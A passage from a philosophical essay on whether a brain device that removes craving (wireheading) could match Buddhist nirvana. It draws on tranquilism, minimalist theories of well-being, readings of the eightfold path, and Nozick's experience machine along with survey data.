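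A better device would alter whatever in the brain makes craving arise. After the operation, the patient would take an insult as calmly as an arahant would. If Siderits is right that mental events are convenient ways of describing physical arrangements, it is hard to see why only meditation could produce this arrangement. At least as far as craving is concerned, the patient and someone who reached the same state through training would differ only in their pasts.

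The appeal to dispositions also raises a problem for anyone who follows Batchelor closely. If nirvana can last just a moment, it doesn't require a lasting disposition. As far as craving is concerned, then, even the crude device that cancels each craving gives its wearer nirvana all day. Batchelor could answer that brief moments matter because people can act well in them and so gradually change their habits. That seems right, but it makes the moments valuable largely for their effects, and people would need them less if a surgeon could change their habits directly.

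### A numbed mind

The most common worry about removing craving is that the person will stop caring about anything. In Buddhist terms, this worry mistakes equanimity for indifference. Tricycle's *Three Teachings on Equanimity* (2026) calls indifference the "near enemy" of equanimity because people easily confuse the two. Equanimity properly goes with compassion, loving-kindness and joy in other people's happiness.

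The *Milindapañha* states that an arahant feels bodily pain but not mental pain. His body "bends, contorts itself and rolls about" in pain while his mind stays steady, like the trunk of a great tree whose branches are shaking in the wind. To reproduce this state, the device would have to let the body feel and react to pain, which an anaesthetic would prevent.

There is some evidence that people can feel pain without being distressed by it, even with no training. *Tranquilism* (Gloor 2017) cites pain asymbolia, a condition in which people say they feel pain but are not bothered by it. An arahant does more than this. Nāgasena says the arahant holds on to the thought that the pain is impermanent and ties his mind to "the post of concentration". Asymbolia is therefore evidence that distress about pain can be separated from pain, which is all the engineers need, but not that the absence of distress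 amounts to wisdom.

It may be difficult to tell from a person's reports whether she is numb. Torges (2026), in *Notes on equanimity from the inside*, describes feeling a deeper equanimity on a meditation retreat than he had ever known. When his mind produced images of all his friends dying horribly, he merely witnessed this and didn't experience it as bad. If a woman with an implant said the same, many people would want the implant removed. Yet Torges says that he still wishes others to be free from suffering and still wants to work towards it, only in a less tight way. Distress at terrible images is therefore evidently a poor test of numbness. A better test would be whether the woman notices when a friend is in trouble, and whether she helps.

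Inactivity doesn't show that craving is gone either. Gloor argues that a severely depressed person who does nothing all day still has craving, because they urgently need to feel different but lack the drive or hope to do anything about it. A badly designed device might remove its wearer's drive but not their craving, leaving them miserable even though they looked serene.

Engineers could try to avoid these problems by designing a device that removes only grasping and leaves pleasure, pain and affection as they were. A Buddhist might doubt that someone who had never trained in compassion would still feel affection without grasping. But many people who have never meditated are kind, and if some of their kindness doesn't come from craving, the device need not affect it.

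### Tranquilism

A Buddhist who worries about breakdowns, hidden tendencies or numbness is concerned with more than whether there is craving at this moment. On tranquilism, the theory of well-being that Gloor sets out in his essay, how good a moment is depends only on the craving in it. The theory, influenced by Buddhism and the Greek philosopher Epicurus, holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change in it. A craving is a consciously felt need to change something about the present experience, and the stronger it is, the worse the moment.

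On this scale, the value of a moment is −*c*, where *c* is the strength of the craving in it, so the highest possible value is zero. Ecstasy and quiet contentment both score zero if neither contains craving, whereas a hedonist scale would rank intense pleasure above calm. Pleasure is useful because it removes craving, but more pleasure is not better in itself.

Gloor gives the example of lying half-asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable. You learn that a minute's walk through the cold would bring you the most intense pleasure of your life. It would last two hours, and you would remember nothing afterwards. A hedonist has a strong reason to get up, but Gloor thinks it perfectly acceptable to stay in bed. You might go because pleasure is one of your goals, or because imagining it had made you crave it, but if you are content where you are, the moment isn't missing anything.

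Our device seems fully acceptable under tranquilism, since every moment of the wearer's life now gets the highest score. How the craving went away doesn't matter under the definition, and Gloor lists "drug-induced contentment" alongside meditative tranquility as a state in which cravings rarely arise. He also says that, under a natural extension of the theory, unconsciousness is among the best states, because nobody is there to find anything wrong. Tranquilism by itself therefore gives no reason to prefer the device to a permanent anaesthetic, which is Westerhoff's problem about death again.

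Tranquilism would also permit devices that a Buddhist would reject because of craving alone. Clinging to a pleasant experience is not a need to change it, so under tranquilism clinging is bad only if it turns into worry. A wirehead who clung to her bliss would crave a great deal in the Buddhist sense but possibly not at all in Gloor's.

Gloor defends tranquilism as a theory about the value of momentary experiences, not of whole lives, and says it is not a complete moral theory. He concedes that a life of nothing but meditative calm, or of constant absorption in video games, may seem from outside to lack something important. He takes Nozick's experience machine to show that people also have goals, and that they want the world actually to go well by those goals, not merely to believe that it does. He thinks the joy of holding one's newborn child would lose much of its appeal if it came from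 trickery and false memories. If achieving goals matters as well as experience, someone who wants to raise a child has a reason to refuse a device that would stop her from doing so, however calm it made her.

With this defence, a tranquilist doesn't have to recommend the device to everyone. But the reason for refusing it comes from the person's goals, and tranquilism adds nothing to that reason. Gloor also denies that there is any goal everyone ought to have, so a woman whose only goal is to be content would have no reason to refuse. Even for people with other goals, our device might not interfere with many of them.

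### Other views that give pleasure no offsetting value

*Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival, 2023) classes tranquilism as a minimalist theory, meaning one that holds a life can go better only by containing less of what is bad. Most other theories assume that enough good can make up for any amount of bad. Ajantaival objects that these theories would therefore rate a life of unbearable agony plus enough pleasure above a completely untroubled life. Minimalists deny that pleasure can offset suffering, so they have no reason to want a device that only adds pleasure to a life already free of trouble. Whether they would want a device that removes trouble depends on what they count as bad.

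Some minimalist theories count only experiences. Epicurus held that the removal of all pain is "the limit of the magnitude of pleasures", in a translation that Voorhoeve quotes, so he would have little to criticize in a device that removed all pain. The meditator Roger Thisdell, whose view Ajantaival summarizes, thinks that every experience contains some unpleasant contraction, which stops only when experience ceases completely. On his view, the best device might be one that ended experience. The philosopher Daniel Breyer reads early Buddhism as a minimalist theory, in which well-being is the cessation of dukkha and everything else is good only so far as it contributes to that. If Breyer is right, once a device had ended its wearer's dukkha, the rest of the path could add nothing to the wearer's well-being.

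Other minimalists count as bad some things that a person may never notice. The philosopher Christoph Fehige locates the bad in frustrated preferences, and he writes that "People need not be aware of their preferences." On this view, a mother who wants her daughter to be safe is worse off if the daughter is in danger, even if an implant keeps the mother calm. Fehige can therefore object to some engineered calm, though his objection weakens if the device also removes the preference. He sees no benefit in creating preferences in order to satisfy them, so he could not object merely because the mother now has fewer preferences.

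Other minimalists list things that are bad for people whatever they feel or want. Ajantaival's examples include false beliefs, ignorance and being manipulated. This version should appeal to Buddhists, but they usually explain why ignorance is bad by pointing to the craving it causes, and the wearer's ignorance no longer causes any. To object to her ignorance, they would have to say that understanding is worth having even when nobody needs it to stop craving.

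## Are understanding and compassion part of the goal, or only means to it?

Buddhists can say that understanding is worth having for its own sake if they make it part of the goal. If wisdom and virtue are only means to ending suffering, anything that ends it sooner will do just as well. But if being wise and kind is part of the goal, a wirehead who is neither has not reached it, however wonderful she feels. Scholars disagree about which is the right way to understand the eightfold path.

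### A ladder and a dance

Finnigan (2017), in *The Nature of a Buddhist Path*, distinguishes an instrumental reading of the path from a constitutive one. On the instrumental reading, right speech, right mindfulness and the other parts of the path are right, and have value, only to the extent that they help end suffering. No part has to be sufficient by itself, but each must be able to make some difference to whether suffering ends. The path may then lose its point once a person reaches the goal, just as she no longer needs a ladder once she has climbed it.

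This suits traditional Buddhists who think that whoever attains nibbāna leaves the world of action. However, as Finnigan points out, a Buddha who no longer acts can't act compassionately. Naturalized Buddhists avoid that problem because their awakened person is alive and still acts. But if kindness was only a means to ending suffering, she has no reason to stay kind once her own suffering is over, unless her kindness keeps it from returning or relieves someone else's.

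On the constitutive reading, the goal is the perfection of the path itself. Finnigan compares it to dancing. Someone who wants to be a graceful dancer achieves this in the dancing, and her grace isn't a separate result, as a prize would be. Nibbāna is then a way of living in which understanding, conduct and attention are at their best. Damien Keown, a scholar of Buddhist ethics, defends an interpretation of this kind. He reads Buddhist ethics as a virtue ethics like Aristotle's, in which a good life is made up of excellent qualities of character and intellect, and denies that it can be utilitarian.

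Most Buddhist schools regard loving-kindness, compassion, joy in other people's happiness and equanimity as characteristic of how a Buddha lives. On Finnigan's account of emotion, these attitudes are more than pleasant feelings, just as fear is more than an unpleasant one. If a dog once attacked a woman outside a certain building, the building may trigger her fear, but she is afraid of dogs. Similarly, compassion is an attitude towards someone's suffering, and it shows in what a person does. An electrode that gave someone a warm feeling would not make her compassionate, because the feeling would not be about anyone.

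This is a good argument against a crude electrode, but it doesn't rule out every device. Brain surgery might one day make a patient notice other people's distress, understand it and go to help. Her compassion would have an object and would affect her conduct. Similarly, a dancer who got her skill from an implant would still dance gracefully. The constitutive reading gives a reason to reject devices that leave out wisdom and virtue, but not one that supplied them, which would hardly be a hedonic shortcut.

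### The evidence for each reading

The four truths seem to imply that understanding and compassion are only means to the goal. Buddhists traditionally compare the truths to a medical diagnosis, in which suffering is the disease and the path is the remedy, and people don't usually think of taking medicine as part of being healthy. Finnigan suggests in reply that a loving and equanimous life may be pleasant in a way that excludes suffering, so that the end of suffering is an aspect of living this way rather than a later effect of it.

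That reply covers only the person who lives this way. If Buddhists want to end everyone's suffering, that person's way of life seems to be valuable because it reduces the suffering of others, which makes the constitutive reading part of a larger instrumental one. Finnigan finds this hard to rebut, but she tentatively suggests that an action's result can complete it. When you comfort a crying friend, perhaps her being comforted completes your action, much as the curve of the mouth is part of a smile. The relief of other people's suffering would then be part of the compassionate life itself.

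Finnigan recognises that the answer has an odd consequence. Someone working to free all beings from suffering wouldn't have performed that action until the last of them was free. She proposes treating this work as a long-term way of living made up of smaller actions that people can complete. But the idea seems strained even for the smaller actions. If you held your friend all night and she cried until morning, most people would say that you had acted compassionately but that it hadn't worked.

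Śāntideva's verses support both readings. He asks how earlier Buddhas could have perfected generosity when the world is still poor, and replies that "the perfection is the mental attitude itself". He resolves to control his mind because he can't control events, just as someone who can't find enough leather to cover the earth can still make a pair of shoes. But he also writes that an intention is great because of its effect and that a person may overlook the moral code at a time of giving, and he argues that we should prevent suffering simply because it is suffering.

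The verse about generosity makes it harder to use Śāntideva against wireheading. If generosity is only an attitude, a machine that filled its user with boundless goodwill would make her perfectly generous even if she never gave anything away. But Śāntideva also distinguishes someone who wants to set out on the bodhisattva's path from someone already travelling it, and ranks the traveller higher. On Finnigan's interpretation, the traveller's compassion shows in her conduct. If so, the machine's user is still only someone who wants to set out.

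The thirteenth-century Japanese Zen master Dōgen is a clearer case. As a young monk he learned that all beings are already enlightened, and he wondered why anyone then needed to practise. He came to think that enlightenment becomes actual in practice, in the middle of everyday life, rather than following as an effect of it. On this view it makes no sense to look for a faster cause of enlightenment. However, Dōgen's reasoning starts from the doctrine that all beings are already enlightened, which a naturalized Buddhist may not accept. Finnigan concludes that each reading fits some respected text, and that anyone who prefers Śāntideva to Dōgen, or the reverse, has to argue for that preference.

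She has also described a problem that comes from Buddhist metaphysics. Philosophers of the Abhidharma, an early systematic school, held that only simple events and the causal relations between them are real, and that wholes, such as a chariot, are convenient fictions. A life of wisdom, virtue and mindfulness is a whole, so these philosophers could accept that wisdom causes other events, but not that it is really part of some further thing called a good life. One possible response is to treat purposes as a kind of cause, as some philosophers of biology do when they say what an organ is for. Another is to follow the later Madhyamaka school, which on one interpretation held that causes are as conventional as wholes. But this response needs a way to decide which conventions about living well to accept, and people often disagree about those even when they agree about ordinary causes, such as fire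 causing smoke.

### Flanagan's account of flourishing

Flanagan gives the best-known naturalized version of the goal. Campbell's review of his book *The Bodhisattva's Brain* quotes his summary of it as "an active life of wisdom, virtue, and mindfulness", which "reliably, but not necessarily" brings a Buddhist kind of happiness. Wisdom here means recognising that everything is impermanent, oneself included. Because flourishing in this sense and happiness are not necessarily connected, a person could have either without the other, and a wirehead could have only the happiness.

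In *Can a Naturalistic Buddhism Make You Happy?*, Flanagan finds it odd to ask whether Socrates or Martin Luther King Jr. was happy, since they lived great lives either way. He also thinks a malevolent person could be happy and still live a worthless life. Following Aristotle, he thinks we can judge whether someone flourished only after her death, when we see how her grandchildren turn out. Brain scans therefore can't detect flourishing. By the same reasoning, an electrode couldn't produce it just by changing what happens inside someone's head.

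It is less clear whether Flanagan would count happiness from a pill as happiness. The pill in his essay is an aspirin, which stops a headache but may not make anyone happy. He uses it to show that ending suffering differs from being happy, not to object to pills. According to Goodman, Flanagan also holds that good feelings don't count if they are gained in a morally unacceptable way. That rules out a torturer's pleasure, but a woman who takes a pill at home has not obviously done anything immoral. The stronger objection comes from his definition of flourishing, because taking a pill is not an active life of wisdom, virtue and mindfulness.

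Flanagan is more explicit about false belief. A review of his earlier book *The Really Hard Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his principle that we should seek "to flourish with the truth by our side". According to the review, he takes seriously the objection that some false beliefs, which psychologists call positive illusions, contribute to happiness and optimism. Like other objections to deception, his principle counts much more strongly against Nozick's machine than against an electrode.

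A stricter requirement would rule out more wireheads. Fink (2013), in *Better to Be a Renunciant*, says that on the Buddhist view we can be truly happy only if we see things as they really are and relinquish our desires. A wirehead who understood her electrode perfectly might still think of the bliss as belonging to a lasting self, in which case she wouldn't be truly happy. She could reply that she is happy enough in the ordinary sense. Fink then asks whether renunciants, even if happier, would have better lives, and we can ask the same about wireheads.

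Finnigan has criticised Flanagan for presenting this kind of flourishing as a core that all Buddhists share. In her view, Buddhists share the four truths and the eightfold path but disagree about what these mean. The earliest teachings describe the goal mostly in negative terms, as the end of suffering. Flanagan's positive account might be a good reconstruction, but he would have to defend it against rivals such as Goodman's consequentialist one. She also notes that he describes the tranquillity of a good life as "caused or constituted" by wisdom, virtue and mindfulness. The difference matters for wireheading because if wisdom only causes tranquillity, something else could cause it instead.

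In his reply, Flanagan says he is claiming less than this. He holds that Buddhism, like every serious ethical tradition, has a picture of a good human life, but he doesn't say that flourishing is the ultimate source of value for traditional Buddhists. He thinks that for them the source lies beyond this world, and he wants to separate this picture from the beliefs around it. He adds that he uses "causes" and "constituents" as cognitive scientists do, so that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. This is a fair defence of his vocabulary, but it leaves the question about shortcuts open, because a scientist who finds that wisdom affects tranquillity can still look for other causes of tranquillity.

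### Awakening as insight or as an altered state

Goodman complains that Flanagan leaves out awakening. He has in mind a state in which someone has lost the sense of a boundary between self and others and responds to whatever happens with spontaneous skill, as people do when an activity completely absorbs them. A person who was always in this state would never act selfishly. Goodman admits that we may have no convincing evidence that anyone can reach such perfection. But experienced meditators report being in the state some of the time, and he thinks their behaviour gives us some reason to believe them.

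Some modern Buddhists would not mind the omission. Love of All Wisdom's *Why is Evan Thompson not a Buddhist?* (2020) expresses no strong commitment to full awakening, partly because traditional Buddhists in Asia have often been guided in practice more by karma than by nirvana. That makes Flanagan's version a smaller departure from how Buddhists have lived, but it is still far from the goal their texts describe.

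Flanagan's own answer to Goodman bears more directly on wireheading. He describes two ways meditation might make people less selfish. It might let them see, correctly, that the self is an illusion. Or it might alter their consciousness so that the self merely seems unreal, perhaps through a kind of hallucination, which loosens their attachments. He favours the second explanation and thinks Buddhists still have to show that the first is right.

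If the second explanation is correct, meditation is one way to alter consciousness, and a drug or an implant might do it equally well. If the first is correct, a device would have to give its wearer the insight as well as the unselfishness. We couldn't tell which is correct just by watching how people behave, since a helpful hallucination and a true insight might make them equally kind. A Buddhist who prefers the insight must therefore value the truth for some reason besides its effect on conduct.

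Goodman has also proposed a simple model of the contentment that Buddhist practice brings. In this model, each of us has a range of conditions we are willing to accept, which he calls an acceptance window, and we suffer when our circumstances fall outside it. We can become more content by improving our circumstances or by widening the window. A fully awakened person's window would include every possible experience. Goodman hopes psychologists will one day be able to measure whether meditation widens it.

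If engineers can measure the width of the window, they can try to increase it. A device that widened it completely would give its wearer a contentment that no change in her circumstances could disturb. Goodman would still not say that she was flourishing in the Buddhist sense, because that requires the virtues. So he too can object only to what the device leaves out of her character, since his model gives no reason to object to how she feels.

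### Transcendence without the supernatural

Lin (2019) argues in *Could the Buddha Have Been a Naturalist?* that the Buddha's teaching loses its purpose, liberation, if we fit it to scientific naturalism, the view that everything is physical and that science is our only reliable source of knowledge. Lin doubts that anyone can deal with suffering adequately in "a mechanical way". He thinks scientific theories alone can't tell us what makes a life meaningful, just as precise measurements of the pigments in an oil painting can't tell us why it is beautiful. By transcendence he means the result of a process of purification. Bodhisattvas transcend worldly concerns while remaining in the world and working for it.

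Lin thinks people can follow the Buddha's teachings without accepting rebirth as a fact. He wants a broader naturalism that has room for values. A Buddhist who gives up only rebirth and the unconditioned can accept most of this, because giving them up doesn't commit her to thinking that science can answer every question.

Lin is right that no brain scan could show whether wireheading is a good way to live. That answers an enthusiast who argues that the electrode must be good because instruments show very high levels of pleasure. But a scan couldn't show that wireheading is bad either. To show that, Lin would need to say which values it fails to serve and why they matter.

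Thompson objects more sharply that Buddhists who treat the path as a way to be happier have made it comfortable. He thinks Buddhist thought is driven by the propositions that all conditioned things are impermanent, unsatisfactory and not-self, and that nirvana is unconditioned peace. These propositions challenge the modern search for happiness and psychological adjustment. He rejects them himself, which is the main reason he isn't a Buddhist, but he thinks every philosophically minded person should confront them.

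Thompson also understands transcendence in non-supernatural terms, as a kind of meaning that scientific naturalism has no concepts for, together with a transformation so radical that it looks transcendent to anyone who hasn't undergone it. The transformation does little to distinguish awakening from wireheading, since surgery that removed all craving would also transform a person radically. His objection to a device would have to come from the kind of meaning involved, and there he appeals to authenticity, which concerns how we choose to lead our lives when we have no fixed nature and are going to die.

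He also raises a problem for recommending virtue as a route to happiness. Bad things often happen to good people, and he thinks Buddhists developed the idea of karma largely to explain this. Without future lives in which the good are rewarded, it isn't obvious that being good generally makes people happier, so we need other reasons for being good.

### Is the constitutive reading an argument or a definition?

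Defining nibbāna as a life of wisdom and compassion doesn't give anyone a reason to pursue it, just as the fact that you can't run a marathon by taking a taxi doesn't give anyone a reason to run marathons. If a Buddhist defines nibbāna this way, a blissful but ignorant person hasn't reached it, but the wirehead can agree and say that she wanted something else.

The textual evidence doesn't tell the wirehead why she should care about the goal. It shows that people within the tradition have thought of the path in this way, which matters to whether the reading is Buddhist. Finnigan's account of emotion shows that a warm feeling isn't compassion, but the wirehead may be happy with the feeling. The suggestion that a compassionate life leaves no room for suffering does give her a reason to want one. But if a device also frees her from suffering, that reason doesn't favour compassion over the device.

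Finnigan is asking how to reconstruct Buddhist ethics and doesn't claim to have proved that wisdom is good in itself, so none of this is a criticism of her. In *On being a good friend to Buddhist Philosophy*, Finnigan (2021) also gives a useful reply to people who think reconstruction is illegitimate. Thompson remarks that Buddhist theories of mind lose their point without karma and rebirth. Finnigan accepts this if it means that a Buddhist who drops karma and rebirth has some rebuilding to do. She rejects the stronger claim that nothing would make sense afterwards, because some Buddhist ideas are much less closely tied to rebirth than others. A naturalized Buddhist may therefore include wisdom and compassion in the goal, provided she says that she is reconstructing it and gives her reasons.

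The most promising argument for the constitutive reading, on which understanding and compassion are part of the goal, comes from comparing two lives. Imagine two sisters who are equally content and equally free of craving. One understands her own mind and notices when her neighbour is lonely. The other is oblivious to both. If we think the first sister has the better life, and would think so even if the neighbour had plenty of other friends, then we already value understanding and kindness for more than their effects. Many people would make that judgement, and it supports the constitutive reading. But a committed hedonist would not, and nothing in the four truths shows that the hedonist is mistaken.

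### A wirehead helps nobody

A Buddhist who values compassion only for its effects can still point out that the neighbour may have no other friends. In an interview with the blogger Jacob Falkovich, a man who meditates for about half an hour a day described authentic Buddhism as more or less a guide to wireheading. He had in mind a strict monk who meditates all day, eats one bowl of rice and has simply found a way to be very happy. A Zen practitioner replied that this view of Buddhism is too narrow. In the Mahāyāna, people practise so that everyone suffers less, themselves included. They work on their own minds because their delusions make them worse at helping others, and they don't seek nirvana for themselves, except perhaps when all beings could attain it together.

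Goodman supports this with an argument from no-self. Mahāyāna Buddhists expect people to become morally better when they realise that there is no separate self, because they then see that the distinction between self and others has no moral importance of its own. But someone who has seen this can't consistently think that the ultimate reason for being good is that it benefits her. What matters in the end, he concludes, must be the welfare of all sentient beings. Together with Śāntideva's verses about suffering, this gives an objection to wireheading:

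1. Suffering occurs, but no lasting self owns it.
2. So no suffering matters more than other suffering just because it is mine.
3. Suffering is bad, and we have reason to prevent it.
4. So I have the same kind of reason to prevent anyone's suffering as to prevent my own.
5. If I withdraw into bliss, I leave suffering that I could have prevented.
6. So I have a reason not to withdraw.

This meets both conditions for a principled objection. It doesn't depend on rebirth or the unconditioned, and it applies to people whatever they prefer, because other people's pain is just as bad even if I would love to spend my life attached to an electrode.

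Campbell reports that Flanagan agrees there is no permanent self but can't see why this should lead to virtue rather than simple hedonism. Someone who accepts that there is no lasting self might conclude that nobody's suffering matters, or that she may as well enjoy whatever pleasant events come along. The third premise blocks the first conclusion, but it is a moral claim that doesn't follow from no-self, and Śāntideva simply says that nobody disputes it. The second conclusion is harder to block. No-self removes one excuse for favouring oneself, that one's future pleasure belongs to the same lasting owner, but people may have other excuses.

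Flanagan himself thinks that a naturalized Buddhism must let people attend first to their own flourishing and that of their loved ones, since individual people are the ones who flourish. This weakens the argument without defeating it. Permission to put oneself first could allow an occasional weekend of wireheading, but it would have to be very broad to allow a whole life of bliss while others were in agony. Flanagan also remarks that many Buddhists who profess no-self are thoroughly selfish. Goodman answers that professing the doctrine is not the same as seeing its truth, and that an instinctive sense of self survives until meditation weakens it. In any case, selfish believers show that the argument often fails to motivate people, but it could still be sound.

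The objection is to withdrawal, though, and a person with an electrode need not withdraw. A nurse whose implant kept her blissful through every shift would neglect nobody, and she might last longer in the job than her exhausted colleagues. Compassion would even favour an electrode for a patient in pain that nothing else could relieve. Falkovich's interviewee said that he worries constantly about AI destroying the world, and that his worry probably reduces total suffering although it increases his own. If he could do the same work without worrying, compassion would give him no reason to keep worrying.

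### If everyone has an electrode

Now suppose that everyone, animals included, is on an electrode, and that reliable machines feed and protect them. The fifth premise is then false, because nobody could prevent any suffering by getting up. Finnigan describes compassion as the aspiration that suffering should diminish, and in this case no suffering remains.

The argument even gives us a reason to bring this situation about, if we could do so without causing much suffering along the way. A bodhisattva with enough electrodes would wirehead everyone else before herself. This is uncomfortably close to the Zen practitioner's account of seeking nirvana only when all beings can attain it together.

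A Buddhist might sensibly want somebody to stay awake in case the machines break down, but that requires only a few caretakers, and everyone else could stay wireheaded. She would do better to appeal to the other attitudes that characterise a Buddha. The wireheads take no joy in other people's happiness, although there are happy people all around them. And loving-kindness is the wish that others be well and happy, which goes beyond wanting their suffering to end.

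Goodman cites a text that compares a bodhisattva's love for all beings to a merchant's love for his only child, which goes down to the marrow. Suppose the merchant learns that his daughter will spend her life wireheaded, smiling, safe and in no pain. He may be relieved, or he may grieve because he had hoped she would learn a trade, have friends and come to understand the world. However much he loves her and wants what is good for her, he can't know which reaction is right without some view of what that good is.

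The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups theories of well-being into three kinds. They identify well-being with pleasure, with getting what one wants, or with certain goods that benefit people whatever they feel or want. If pleasure is all that matters, his daughter lacks nothing. If getting what she wants matters, whether she lacks anything depends on what she wants. A Buddhist who counts wisdom and compassion among the goods of the third kind can say that the whole wireheaded population is badly off. Goodman could say this, because the consequentialism he defends counts character as part of a person's welfare. Finnigan observes that such a view fits the constitutive reading better than the instrumental one.

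But then the objection depends on the constitutive reading, and concern for others no longer supports it independently. In a world without suffering, people who lack compassion are missing something if compassion is good in itself, but not if it is good only because it relieves suffering. No-self can't settle which of these is true, because it bears on whose welfare counts, not on what welfare is.

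## Is what remains only a preference or a wish for authenticity?

Philosophers who deny that welfare is only pleasure usually appeal to Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists twenty-eight who treat it as a knockdown argument. A Buddhist could also use it to argue that a happy wirehead lacks something. But her objection would then be Nozick's, and she may not be able to accept his reasons, because some seem to assume the lasting self that she denies.

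In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick gives three reasons for staying out of the tank. First, we want to write the novel or make the friend, not just feel as if we had. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave, kind or witty, but an "indeterminate blob". Third, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He thinks this third reason explains why people argue so intensely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a way to that deeper reality. People disagree about meditation in a similar way.

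Nozick then imagines better machines. One would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and another would produce in the world any result we would have produced ourselves. He is most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us". But he doesn't explain why a good trait would be worth less because a machine had supplied it, so his worry doesn't clearly give Buddhists an objection to surgery that made a patient compassionate. In 1989 he also allowed that time in the tank might change someone in a way that benefited her life afterwards.

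### Why reality might matter

On the preference reading of Nozick's argument, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Most of us want to write the novel as well as to feel that we have written it, so most of us would be worse off in the tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that, on this reading, people who do want to plug in would be better off inside. An objection based on preference therefore doesn't apply to everyone, so it fails the first condition for a principled objection.

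Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that the thought experiment can't support any theory of well-being, including the preference theory, because it already assumes the preference theory. The encyclopedia entry suggests that we can avoid this problem by treating people's wants as evidence. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and perhaps the best explanation is that reality is worth caring about. This inference doesn't assume that wanting a thing makes it good, but it does assume that people refuse the machine because they care about reality.

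Nozick rejected the preference reading. In the 1989 version he wrote that a connection to reality is "important whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it. He asks what we would wish for our children. Suppose one of them is proud of her art while the critics secretly snicker, her husband hides his affairs, and her children pretend to love her. She never finds out, but few of us would say she had a wonderful life.

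The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner takes a position between these two. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), he agrees with hedonists that nothing can make a person's life better or worse unless it affects her experience. He thinks preference theories go wrong here, since a person's wish can come true far away, or after her death, without her knowing. But he also thinks agreeable experience isn't enough. People who discover that their achievements or friendships were a sham feel hurt and angry, which shows that they cared about how things really were. He suggests that we might understand enjoyment as a response to real conditions, so that only someone who is actually playing tennis can enjoy a game of tennis.

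In Sumner's later theory, which Petersen (2009) discusses, welfare is authentic happiness. A person must find her life satisfying, and her endorsement of it must be informed and autonomous, so it can't depend on ignorance or manipulation. She decides how much being misinformed matters. *Authentic Happiness* (2010) objects that these conditions make the theory extremely subjective. For example, if a wirehead knows all about her electrode and is satisfied with her life, Sumner can't call her happiness inauthentic. He could do so only if the current had produced her approval as well as her pleasure, because she would then have been manipulated into approving.

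### What people choose

Nozick expected his readers to refuse the machine, and most do. When Weijers gave the 1974 version to first-year students of philosophy and marketing, 66 of 79 (84 per cent) chose reality.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and to say whether they wanted to disconnect. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent of students who were told nothing about their real life chose to disconnect. Among those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent did, and among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, only half did. De Brigard attributes these results to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's current situation. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and adds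 that risk aversion may contribute.

The study is suggestive but small, with 24 students in each group. The 13 per cent were three people, and De Brigard didn't ask anyone Nozick's original question. The encyclopedia entry gives only the 13 per cent and leaves out the prison, which makes people sound far more attached to the machine than they were. Rowland points out that the reversed question is open to the same bias, because the machine is now the status quo. The philosopher Basil Smith raised a different problem, that a person who leaves the machine also loses everyone she knows, which isn't an irrational reason to stay.

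Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself most there. A small majority, 55 per cent, thought Boris should connect for good. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports later surveys that asked American adults what would be best for themselves. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Of another 101, who read that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, 68 per cent said so, which suggests that much of what people value in reality is the other people in it.

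None of these machines is an electrode, and the survey that comes closest is by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, which the encyclopedia entry describes. In it, 29 per cent of participants favoured the experience machine, but 53 per cent favoured a pill that would greatly increase their pleasure without changing how they perceived the world. Yet when Kelly Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was attached to a machine for pure pleasure, 5.3 per cent thought we should try to bring it about. The two results are compatible, because a person can want a pill without wanting it for the whole world. Inglis's participants may also have imagined something dull or disgusting, since her machine produced a constant high like that of heroin.

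People also find it hard to answer the question Nozick asked. Guido Löhr found that 39 per cent of the laypeople who chose reality, and 46 per cent of the philosophers, had ignored or added to the terms of the thought experiment. Some philosophers said they couldn't neglect a husband or a son, although Nozick said to set such duties aside. The surveys therefore don't show whether reality is good in itself, but they do show that a sizeable minority, and sometimes a majority, would accept engineered happiness, so a Buddhist can't assume that everyone wants to refuse it.

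### Can a Buddhist use either reading?

A Buddhist can't say that people are better off whenever they get what they want, because she thinks most people are badly wrong about what to want. But a Buddhist preference theory could count only wants that don't come from ignorance. Framarin and Harris cite the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who, like Siderits, separates motives that come from ignorance from those that don't. For Dharmakīrti, ignorant motives depend on mistakes such as taking something to be eternal, pleasant, a self or the property of a self.

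Whether this excludes wireheading depends on what the wirehead believes. She may want the current because she thinks the bliss will belong to her forever, or she may know that it will stop and that no lasting self enjoys it. The leper at the fire pit might be wrong to think the heat is pleasant, but we had no reason to doubt that the bliss from the improved device is pleasant.

Authenticity seems even less promising for a Buddhist if it means being true to one's real self, since no-self implies that nobody has one. But Sumner's theory needs only someone who knows the relevant facts and judges her own life, and a Buddhist can speak of persons in that everyday sense. His account of suffering also resembles the Buddhist one. He distinguishes pain, a sensation, from suffering, a response to one's situation, and cites patients who said after a lobotomy that they still felt pain but no longer minded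 it. A Buddhist would still have difficulty with Sumner's theory because he lets each person decide how much the truth matters to her, and the Buddha didn't leave that to Māgaṇḍiya, who was quite satisfied with his life.

Javier Hidalgo argues that Buddhists of one school should reject all three of Nozick's reasons. These include the wish for contact with a deeper reality, which sounds the most Buddhist of the three.

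### Hidalgo's case for Buddhist hedonism

Hidalgo, in *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare*, starts from the Abhidharma view that wholes are only convenient fictions. He doesn't claim that the Abhidharma philosophers were hedonists. He thinks their view of what exists commits them to welfare hedonism, whether or not they noticed:

1. Only dharmas ultimately exist. These are simple, momentary events, such as one appearance of red or one moment of feeling.
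2. Only what ultimately exists can be good in itself.
3. So anything that is good in itself must be a dharma.
4. The only dharma that could plausibly be good in itself is pleasant feeling.
5. So only pleasant feeling is good in itself.

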